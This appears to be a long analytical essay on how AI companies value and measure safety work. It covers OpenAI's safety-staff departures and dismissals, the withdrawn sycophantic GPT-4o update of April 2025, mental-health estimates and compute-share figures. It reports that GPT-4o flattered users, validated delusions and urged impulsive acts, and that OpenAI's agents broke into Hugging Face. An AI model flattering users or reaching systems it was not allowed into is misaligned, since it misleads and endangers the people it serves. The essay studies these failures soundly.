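Leike publicly explained his resignation, complaining that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. His team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, he said, and had sometimes struggled for compute. Leike knew the team's needs better than almost anyone, and Kahn's sources confirmed what he said about compute. But he was also a manager whose requests had been refused, and managers of all kinds believe their teams deserve more.

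Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent departures, including Leike's and Sutskever's, among people known for their concerns about AI safety. OpenAI had reportedly fired two of the others, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April for allegedly leaking information. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had already quit because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

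Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of some 30 people who had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI were left by August 2024 (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He thought the others had given up one by one, without coordinating. He said that people focused on AGI safety were being "increasingly marginalized" and that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence on what researchers could publish about the risks. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

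The estimate comes from one critic, who had left the company four months earlier, and it covers only part of OpenAI's safety effort. Kokotajlo himself said that some of the remaining researchers had moved to teams where they could do similar work, and other staff worked on the safety of current models. Judging whether safety staff were leaving unusually fast would also require the departure rate for OpenAI's other researchers, whom competitors were presumably trying to hire as well.

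People who leave a company are an unrepresentative sample of its staff. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, 20 of whom think it treats safety badly. If half of those 20 leave in a year, along with 5 percent of the other 80, ten of the fourteen leavers will be critics. A journalist who interviewed all fourteen would find that 71 percent thought the company treated safety badly, compared with 20 percent of the original staff. Leavers who agree to interviews are probably more critical still.

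This bias is limited in OpenAI's case because, if Kokotajlo's numbers are roughly right, almost half of the group left. But they did not all leave for the same reason. Kokotajlo said he couldn't speak for everyone, and Sutskever wrote on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial".

OpenAI's contracts also kept some critics quiet. Its exit agreements said that the company could take back vested equity, the stake an employee had already earned, from former employees who criticised OpenAI or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Employees who refused to sign would lose the equity too. After journalists revealed these terms, Altman said that he had not known of the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing the documents. Until then, departing researchers had a strong financial reason to keep complaints to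 themselves. Unhappy people are overrepresented among those who spoke publicly, but some others who were unhappy probably said nothing.

Two years later, a few witnesses testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns a competitor. He alleged that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny* reports the testimony of Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who joined in 2021 and left in 2024 after OpenAI disbanded her team. She said that people commonly talked about AGI and safety when she arrived, but that over time OpenAI became "more like a product-focused organization". Miller's (2026) *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* reports that other witnesses, including OpenAI's "chief futurist", disputed the claim that it had given up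 its safety commitments. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company that sells a popular product will talk about it more whether or not it has cut its safety work.

### Three dismissals and a resignation

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. That summer, Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR had investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

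In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang thought the dismissals would teach remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be fired next.

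OpenAI denied this. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement of 9 October in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They mentioned a breach of trust that went beyond what the fired researchers had described, but did not explain it. They also wrote that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that.

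Outsiders can't settle the dispute because OpenAI has not published the evidence. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that most outside commentators believed the researchers, partly because of the company's record. Aschenbrenner had also said that OpenAI fired him on a pretext, after he took security concerns to the board. Mowshowitz accepts that an employer might fire someone for good reasons that it cannot properly disclose.

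Even the full file might not show whether safety staff have low standing at OpenAI. To judge that, one would need to know whether the company would have fired a capability researcher for sharing similar material with an outsider such as a supplier. Whatever their reason, the dismissals may have affected the staff who remain. A safety researcher who isn't sure what she may tell an outside evaluator will probably share less, and the three asked OpenAI to clarify what staff are allowed to do.

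Their letter also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside safety assessors and to preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models. OpenAI said it agreed. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of Altman's earlier pledge to give them the same access as employees. Korbak had feared that OpenAI might be using the dismissals to end its work with METR, but the agreements suggest that it was not.

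David Robinson resigned at about the same time. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports it publishes with major launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he blamed the company's culture. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his criticism of "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

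Robinson was objecting to a version of "fix on failure", the policy Quiggin recommended for most computers before 2000, with an exception for critical systems. Robinson thinks advanced AI is now one of those systems. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he wants AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning.

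Iterative deployment leaves a record of the faults that people repair but not of the ones they prevent, which may be part of its appeal to managers. But Robinson's explanation, in the passages quoted by Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, is that people who have succeeded through extreme confidence are too optimistic about solving problems as they arise. Better measurement might not change the minds of people who expect to solve every problem.

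He also thinks stronger incentives for safety will have to come from outside the companies. He told the Associated Press that the voluntary safety accord AI companies had just signed at the White House was "no substitute for hard law". OpenAI answered his essay by saying that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had done so on 28 September, when it cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done badly in the safety staff's internal alignment tests.

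### Pay, promotion and credit

If OpenAI values safety work less because its results are invisible, the difference might appear in safety staff's salaries and careers. Repenning and Sterman found that firms promote the people who rescue late projects. AI companies could similarly reward staff for a successful launch but not for a year in which nothing went wrong.

In their testimony, the former OpenAI employees complain about compute, influence, publication and trust. Their accounts contain no salaries, bonuses or promotion rates, so they can't show whether a safety researcher is paid less or promoted more slowly than an equally able capability researcher. They also don't cover Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A company could use its own records to compare the pay and grade over time of safety and capability researchers hired in the same year at the same level.

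The exit agreements show that OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity. Suppose a safety researcher holds equity worth $2 million and finds a flaw that would take two months to fix. If the delay lowers the company's value by 3 percent, it costs her $60,000. If releasing the model with the flaw has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that makes her equity worthless, fixing it saves her only $20,000 in expected losses, even if the disaster would also kill people. She may insist on the delay anyway, because she cares about those people or about doing her job well. But equity rewards her for the company's success, and harm to others reduces her pay only as far as it hurts the company.

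Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests paying such a researcher a fixed salary without equity instead. But if other companies offer equity and OpenAI's safety team does not, talented people may choose capability research for the money.

Credit for safety work tied to launches is a little easier to trace. Robinson's reports appeared with every major release, and he said he had overseen them for 12 of OpenAI's most advanced models. Such work has a deadline and an obvious connection to the product. The Superalignment team was preparing for systems that did not exist, and its success might not have become visible for years, if ever. This difference may be one reason testing and reporting continued after OpenAI disbanded the team. Another is that customers and governments expect a company to test what it sells.

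### Would a measure of averted harm have changed the allocation?

According to Kahn's sources, the team depended on Sutskever to win its arguments about compute and had nobody to replace him. If there had been a reliable way in early 2024 to measure how much the team's research reduced the risk of catastrophe, convincing results would have made the team less dependent on him, because anyone on the staff or the board could have cited them. The measure might also have shown that the research was achieving very little, in which case a smaller allocation would have been right.

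OpenAI's original announcement in 2023 mentions "increasingly useful metrics for progress" on alignment. But these metrics measured progress on a technical problem, and nobody could convert that into an estimate of how much it lowered the probability of disaster.

Altman and Brockman's preference for a tight feedback loop fits the measurement explanation well, since tests on an existing model give quick results. It also fits the view that OpenAI wanted its safety staff to help it release products, since it needs those tests before a launch. Leike's remark about shiny products supports the second explanation, but the available evidence can't distinguish between them.

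Even a perfect measure of the benefits would not have removed the conflict between OpenAI's interests and everyone else's. Suppose it were known that an extra tenth of the company's compute, at a cost of $500 million, would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. If the catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion, the reduction is worth $10 billion, or twenty times its cost. If OpenAI is worth $100 billion and would lose all of that value in the catastrophe, the reduction is worth only $100 million to the company, a fifth of the cost. An owner who cared only about money would therefore refuse the request.

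Unlike that owner, OpenAI's nonprofit board should have counted the full $10 billion, because it controlled the company under a charter that says AGI should benefit all of humanity. Managers who took the charter seriously could have used the measure to justify spending more. By early 2024, however, the people most likely to act on it had lost much of their power. Sutskever and several other directors who had voted to remove Altman had left the board, and Goldman reports that three of the departed directors had focused on AGI safety.

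Most of Kahn's sources say that the team had more trouble getting compute after the November 2023 crisis. The conflict over Altman explains that timing better than poor measurement does, because the benefits of alignment research were as hard to measure in October 2023 as in January 2024. Poor measurement may still explain why the team was vulnerable when it lost its protector.

The pledge's vague wording made the shortage easier to defend but did not cause it. OpenAI could have promised a named team a set number of chip-hours each quarter and reported the total to its board. Within three months, board members could have seen whether the company was keeping its word, without knowing how much harm the research averted. This input measure can't show whether the compute does any good, but it would have forced OpenAI's leaders to admit that they were breaking the promise or to change it openly.

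Some of the disagreement was probably about the danger itself. In 2024, prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a cofounder of Google Brain, thought that AGI was decades away and that fears about it were overblown. A manager who agreed with them would see little reason to give a fifth of her compute to controlling superintelligence, and no disaster had happened that might have changed her mind. OpenAI's leaders had publicly taken the opposite view when they announced the team, but people can sign a statement about extinction and still feel that this quarter's product is more urgent. After the Hugging Face breach caused harm that everyone could see, the company accepted new safety monitoring. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, the monitoring used about as large a percentage of compute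 as the old pledge had promised, though not of the same total.

OpenAI's own records could help explain why managers refused Superalignment's requests for flex compute. Long-range capability research, such as work on a training method that may not produce useful results for five years, is also hard to measure but is not safety work. If managers refused flex compute to those teams as often as to Superalignment, they were probably favouring quick results of any kind. If they granted it to those teams, Superalignment's politics or subject would explain the refusals better than the difficulty of measuring its results. Kahn's article gives no refusal rate for other teams, but some must have been refused too, since everyone at an AI company wants more chips.

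## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user ratings against testers' doubts

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. Users liked the new version in a trial. Some of the company's expert testers thought it seemed slightly off, but they had no measurement to compare with the users' ratings. OpenAI released the update, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much.

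OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April 2025 and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or helpful. OpenAI wrote that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### How training came to reward flattery

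In the last stage of training, the model writes responses to prompts, and OpenAI scores them and adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

The weights on these signals can determine which answer scores higher. After the update, one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. The honest answer scores higher overall, by 7.2 to 5.8, if quality counts for 80 percent of the total, but the flattering answer scores higher, by 7 to 6, if quality and approval count equally.

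The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The new signal and the update's other changes had each looked beneficial on their own. But OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

According to a Wall Street Journal article reproduced in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), OpenAI had trained GPT-4o from the start on users' choices between pairs of answers. Early versions trained this way hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of two models. Engineers kept relying on user preferences for later updates, although some colleagues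 had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

### The trial and the testers

In an A/B test, a company gives a new version of a product to a random sample of users while the others keep the old one. Because chance decides who gets which version, a large enough difference between the groups can be attributed to the new version. OpenAI compared thumbs-up rates, preferences between answers, and how much people used ChatGPT.

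*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate updates and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. In an A/B test, users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

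A test like this is good at detecting changes in common behaviour. For the significance and power used earlier, detecting a rise in the share of users who return each day from 50 to 51 percent takes

7.84 × (0.2500 + 0.2499) / 0.01² ≈ 39,200 users in each group

Now suppose that an update raises the share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week from 0.07 percent, which OpenAI later estimated, to 0.08 percent. Among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week that April, this would be another 50,000 people. Detecting it takes

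7.84 × (0.0007 + 0.0008) / 0.0001² ≈ 1.2 million users in each group

OpenAI had enough users for that, but it was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. A short trial would also miss any harm that takes weeks to develop. In its first explanation, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before a release, experienced staff also talk to the new model at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had reported that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

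OpenAI's account describes a vaguer warning. The company wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Both versions could be true if the Slack discussion was not part of the formal test. Each side also had a reason to remember the warning as it did, since a clear warning makes the testers look better and the managers worse.

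OpenAI says it had to choose between the good test results and the testers' subjective doubts, and that it launched because users had liked the model. People tend to like flattery, so the users' ratings did not really contradict the testers.

Suppose that one update in ten is too sycophantic, and that testers feel uneasy about 80 percent of those and 20 percent of the sound ones. If testers report unease about an update, the chance that it is sycophantic is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31 percent. Suppose also that a sycophantic update wins its A/B test 90 percent of the time and a sound one 50 percent. If the update that made testers uneasy then wins its test, the chance rises to 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.09), or 44 percent. With these invented numbers, the winning result should have made managers more worried about sycophancy. If a delay would have exposed the problem, it would have been worthwhile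 if a bad release did more than 2.25 times as much harm as the delay.

### Why nobody had a number for flattery

The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers to questions on subjects such as suicide. It tested for deception and made-up facts mainly to track progress. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

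Testers can measure sycophancy without much difficulty by posing as users with opposite opinions, asking a model the same question, and counting how often the answer changes to suit the user. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged flattery.

By contrast, OpenAI had been tracking how often people used ChatGPT since early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement company that it later bought. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalled that the tracking was controversial because researchers did not see why usage should matter. OpenAI later showed daily user counts on internal dashboards and promoted them at staff meetings. The testers had no number for their doubts partly because OpenAI had chosen to measure usage first.

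Safety researchers had a similar problem with a study they ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For a month, 981 people used ChatGPT daily, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. They may have been worse off to begin with, so this does not show that heavy use harmed them. The researchers suggested reminding people to take breaks during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study too small and poorly designed. OpenAI adopted the idea months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. The criticism of the study may have been fair, but a break reminder takes little effort to add, and waiting for better evidence risked more people getting hurt.

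### The withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Over the weekend, users posted examples of its flattery. Fortune describes a screenshot in which the model enthusiastically encouraged someone who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

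The previous version, called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI told users that GG was more balanced, but Altman had just posted that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. The company did not return to an earlier version because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

The more serious problem started before HH and lasted much longer. In March, Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who thought ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails. The Times eventually found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The count alone can't show how many of these crises would have happened without the chatbot.

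### A rule that doubts can stop a launch

In its second explanation, OpenAI promised to treat deception, invented facts, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release. It committed to acting on indirect measures or on testers' judgement "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said that it would:

- add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve its other tests and A/B experiments;
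- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

Three days earlier it had also promised to give long-term user satisfaction heavy weight in how it used feedback.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has used the blocking rule, because a company can hold back an update for a few weeks without announcing it. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 shows that a model's bad behaviour can stop a launch. But the safety staff had test results then, so that case doesn't show what happens when they have only doubts.

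In December 2025, OpenAI's executives overruled employees who wanted to delay another model, GPT-5.2, so they could improve it, according to the Journal article in Low. The article does not mention safety as their reason. Altman had just declared a "code red" over competition from Google, telling staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and to aim for the top of LM Arena. OpenAI replied that it carefully balanced user feedback with expert review and had changed its training so that feedback could not have too much influence.

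A lawsuit by Florida makes a stronger claim about the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports the allegation that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to one week to launch a day before Google, and that Altman overruled staff who asked for more time. If a court finds this true, competition would explain the decision better than poor measurement would, since the staff were asking for time to measure the risks.

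### Counting users in distress

In October 2025, six months after the withdrawal, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users had worrying conversations and how often ChatGPT responded badly. With help from more than 170 clinicians, the company had defined in detail what counted as a worrying conversation and as a good response, and had then looked for such conversations among its users. In the table, a bad response is one that did not fully meet OpenAI's guidelines, and the user numbers assume 800 million weekly users.

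| | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent | Emotional attachment to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% (560,000) | 0.15% (1.2 million) | 0.15% (1.2 million) |
| Fall in bad responses in real use, compared with GPT-5 in August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in bad responses as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Score on automated tests, August and October | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

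The signs are so rare that a small change in the false-positive rate can greatly change the user estimates. Suppose that 0.05 percent of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that OpenAI's system detects 80 percent of them but also wrongly flags 0.03 percent of everyone else. It will flag 0.07 percent of users in total. If it wrongly flags 0.06 percent instead, the same total would mean that only 0.0125 percent of users really show signs, a quarter as many. OpenAI warns that its system produces false positives and that the estimates may change materially, but it gives no error rates.

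Some of these users, like those in the Times's cases, might have been in distress even without ChatGPT. The estimates also don't measure the effect of the April update, because OpenAI made no comparable count before it.

The improvements in the model's responses are easier to believe, though probably smaller than the most impressive figures suggest. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. This lowers the starting score. If a model fails half of all hard conversations at random and a tester keeps only the failures, the same model will pass about half of them on a second attempt. The clinicians' ratings don't depend on the August score, but the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if two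 people rated responses by coin toss.

Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the charity Common Sense Media also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. None of these tests measured whether users were healthier afterwards.

Once OpenAI had measures of emotional reliance and of emergencies such as psychosis, it added them to its standard safety tests for future models, as one would expect if poor measurement had been part of the problem. But the pressure to increase usage continued. That same October, Turley told staff that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

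Many users complained that GPT-5, the safer model, was cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Fortune (2026) reports that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o every day when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, but some of them objected strongly. Users knew when they had lost a chatbot they loved, but they had no way of knowing whether the new model had spared them a crisis.

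### If OpenAI had waited

If OpenAI had listened to its testers and held HH back, nobody would have posted screenshots, and the company would have had less reason to hurry its work on sycophancy tests. The product team could have used the A/B test to estimate how many daily users the company was losing because of the delay. The testers would still have had only a feeling that something was off, and their colleagues might reasonably have concluded that they were worrying too much about tone.

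OpenAI learned from the HH update because the flattery was obvious to millions of people within a weekend and the company could undo the update in a day. As a result, it adopted a rule that testers' doubts may block a launch. But whenever the rule stops a harmful launch, anyone who saw only the good ratings will think the doubts were a false alarm.

OpenAI could partly solve this by keeping the versions it blocks and running new tests on them later, much as engineers set computer clocks forward before the year 2000. If OpenAI had blocked HH, a later sycophancy test would have shown how often it flattered people, and so whether the testers had been right, but not how many people the model would have hurt if released.

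## What AI companies report spending on safety

AI companies can measure the resources they spend on preventing disasters, such as staff and compute, far more easily than they can estimate the harm they have averted. Yet they publish hardly any of these measures, and the most informative one covers a single week at Anthropic.

### One week of Anthropic's compute

Anthropic reported that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026. Within the research that AI led, the share was about 12 percent. Anthropic published these figures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes three measurements to help outsiders follow what happens inside AI companies: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their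 compute.

The 12 percent is safety's share of AI-led research, as Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead describes it as the share of all research compute that AI-led work used. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6 to 12 percent of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", which is only one kind of safety work.

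The two percentages imply that AI-led work used at most half of the research compute, because 12 percent of any larger share would exceed the 6 percent that safety work received in total. If AI-led work used a quarter, its safety portion was 3 percent of all research compute, and safety's share of the remaining research was 3/75, or 4 percent.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) calls for data on whether automating AI research speeds up capabilities more than safety. In one week at Anthropic, AI-led research leaned more towards safety than other research did. This may only be because people still launched the largest training runs, which use enormous amounts of compute and count as capability research.

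Anthropic's count of safety work included alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). But a lot of research serves both safety and capability. Training a coding agent to stay within its instructions makes it less likely to delete a customer's files and easier to sell. When compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, and Soni reports that the company calls its figures conservative for this reason.

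A company might spend 6 percent of its research compute on pure safety work, 84 percent on pure capability research, and 10 percent on work that serves both equally. It could report its safety share as 6 percent by counting the mixed work as capability research, 16 percent by counting it as safety work, or 11 percent by splitting it evenly. The first method gives the lowest figure, so the company can't be using it to make its safety share look larger. That method also suits Anthropic's aim of showing how fast AI is developing, because mixed work speeds up development even if it also improves safety.

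The figures are conservative only in this respect. An evaluation helps a safety team judge how dangerous a model is, but it can also show engineers where the model is weak. Anthropic presumably still counted a project as safety work if it mostly served safety but also made the model somewhat more capable.

A week is also a short sample. For example, safety research might use 4 units of compute every week and everyday capability research 36. In some weeks a big training run might use another 60 units, and in other weeks those chips might serve customers. Safety's share of research compute would be 4 percent in a week with a training run and 10 percent in a week without one, although the safety team does the same work in both.

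Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a very large model. Six percent of the compute could therefore support a much larger share of the researchers.

### Counting safety staff from outside

The companies don't say how many safety researchers they have, and they declined to give staff numbers to a Bloomberg columnist for a column that Mint published in March 2026. The columnist turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. It identified 373 full-time safety staff, 119 of them at Anthropic. The four companies had an estimated total of more than 11,000 employees, so the 373 made up at most 3.4 percent.

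This method can undercount or overcount safety staff. Someone whose profile lists only "member of technical staff" may or may not work on safety, and people with no public profile are easy to miss. But Glass.ai considered safety fellows on temporary contracts and people who took part in bug bounties, which are rewards for finding flaws. It also defined safety work broadly, including security and keeping chatbots from driving users into psychosis.

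OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none of them would give a better number. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams, and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks from advanced AI. xAI did not reply.

Anthropic has a point, because an engineer who spends two days a week on safeguards doesn't look like a safety employee on LinkedIn, and a company where everyone took some responsibility for safety might not need a large safety team. But if a third of the staff at the four companies worked on safety, that would be about 3,700 people, and Glass.ai would have missed nine out of ten of them. It seems more plausible that it missed half. The companies could determine the actual number from their own records.

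The 3.4 percent is a share of all employees, including lawyers and sales staff, so it also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6 percent of research compute. If only half of the 11,000 were researchers and engineers, the 373 people would be 6.8 percent of that half.

The columnist sees the small numbers as a sign of low priority, and mentions that one person was the main author of the 84-page constitution that guides the behaviour of Anthropic's model Claude. The columnist also cites DeepMind's research on protein folding, which a core team of roughly a dozen people carried out at a company of about 4,000. But that research earned DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a Nobel Prize, so headcount is a poor guide to what a safety team might achieve.

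### Safety research in Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's draft prospectus, which Reuters reviewed before its publication, devoted about 80 pages to risks, including catastrophic ones. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, the draft gave no figure for spending on safety research. Anthropic told investors that the returns on this spending were unclear and that safety research competed with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

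The public filing does show what Anthropic pays for compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that compute cost the company $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion for serving customers and at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool for all these purposes and does not disclose how it decides what share each one gets.

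The July percentage and these accounts give a rough idea of what safety research costs in compute. Six percent of $5.93 billion is about $360 million over the half year, or about $14 million a week. That is 4 percent of the whole compute bill. This estimate assumes that the July week was typical and that the $5.93 billion all went to research, although some of it paid for employees' everyday use of Claude.

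The accounts also allow a rough estimate of what this compute could have earned. Anthropic says customers want more compute than it has. In the first half of 2026, it took in $16.29 billion, or almost $7 for every dollar it spent serving them. At that rate, moving a week's safety compute to customers would bring in about $95 million. The actual gain would probably be much smaller, because an additional customer is likely to be worth less than the average one.

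Managers also give up such revenue for capability research, which uses far more compute than customers do and may earn nothing until the next model comes out. So a delayed and uncertain return doesn't by itself prevent a project from getting chips. Anthropic told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. Capability researchers can point to earlier models that brought in customers and revenue, but safety researchers have no similar record of averted catastrophes.

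### Proposals for a fixed share

If nobody can calculate the right amount of safety research, companies could agree on a percentage and stick to it. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was an attempt at this. In 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others proposed devoting a third of AI research budgets to safety. In November 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong proposed 25 percent by the time AI reaches a capability threshold. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could require companies to use at least 25 percent of their compute for safety work and at least 70 percent for serving customers.

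A third and a quarter are round numbers, and a more exact figure would be hard to justify without estimating how much harm each extra hour of compute averts. Bengio's third is a share of research budgets, while AI Futures Project's 25 percent is a share of all compute. If 70 percent of compute served customers and 25 percent went to safety, only 5 percent would remain for everything else, including capability research. Safety work would then get five sixths of the compute that wasn't serving customers.

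A company can also raise safety's share in two quite different ways. If S is the compute for safety research and C the compute for capability research, then

safety's share = S / (S + C)

In Anthropic's July week, S was 6 and C was 94. The company could reach 25 percent by keeping C at 94 and raising S to about 31, which would give its safety researchers five times as much compute. It could also keep S at 6 and cut C to 18. Safety researchers would get no extra compute, but capability research would lose four fifths of its compute, so they would probably have more time before the next dangerous model arrives. Which option is better depends on whether the safety researchers need compute or time more.

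### Where capability research ends

Any fixed share needs a rule for what counts toward it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system of accounts for compute. A company would log which chips each job used and for how long. For research jobs, it would also log the owner, the code and data, and any AI agent that started the job. The company would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit, have AI and human reviewers sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and estimate how much capacity was idle.

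The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error, and an outside auditor would check them. The company would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 of the projects that it had not counted as capability research, choosing them in proportion to the compute they used. If it drew the 30 independently, a project that used a tenth of the compute in this group would have a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of appearing at least once.

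Dean and Larsen classify research more strictly than Anthropic did, counting any job that makes AI more capable as capability research, even if it also makes AI safer. This covers experiments to improve algorithms and data, producing and filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal use of AI to help with these. They admit that their definition isn't crisp and has many edge cases, but they don't think the exact wording matters much, as long as a company can't make large capability gains with compute that it has classed as something else.

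Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define capability research in a way that companies couldn't avoid by reframing their work. They point out that the simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does. Companies couldn't get around it, but a limit on capability research would then also limit safety research. So they exempt narrowly defined safety work and product development. In doubtful cases, they would rather count a harmless project as capability research than exempt one that speeds up AI progress. They don't worry much about projects that use little compute.

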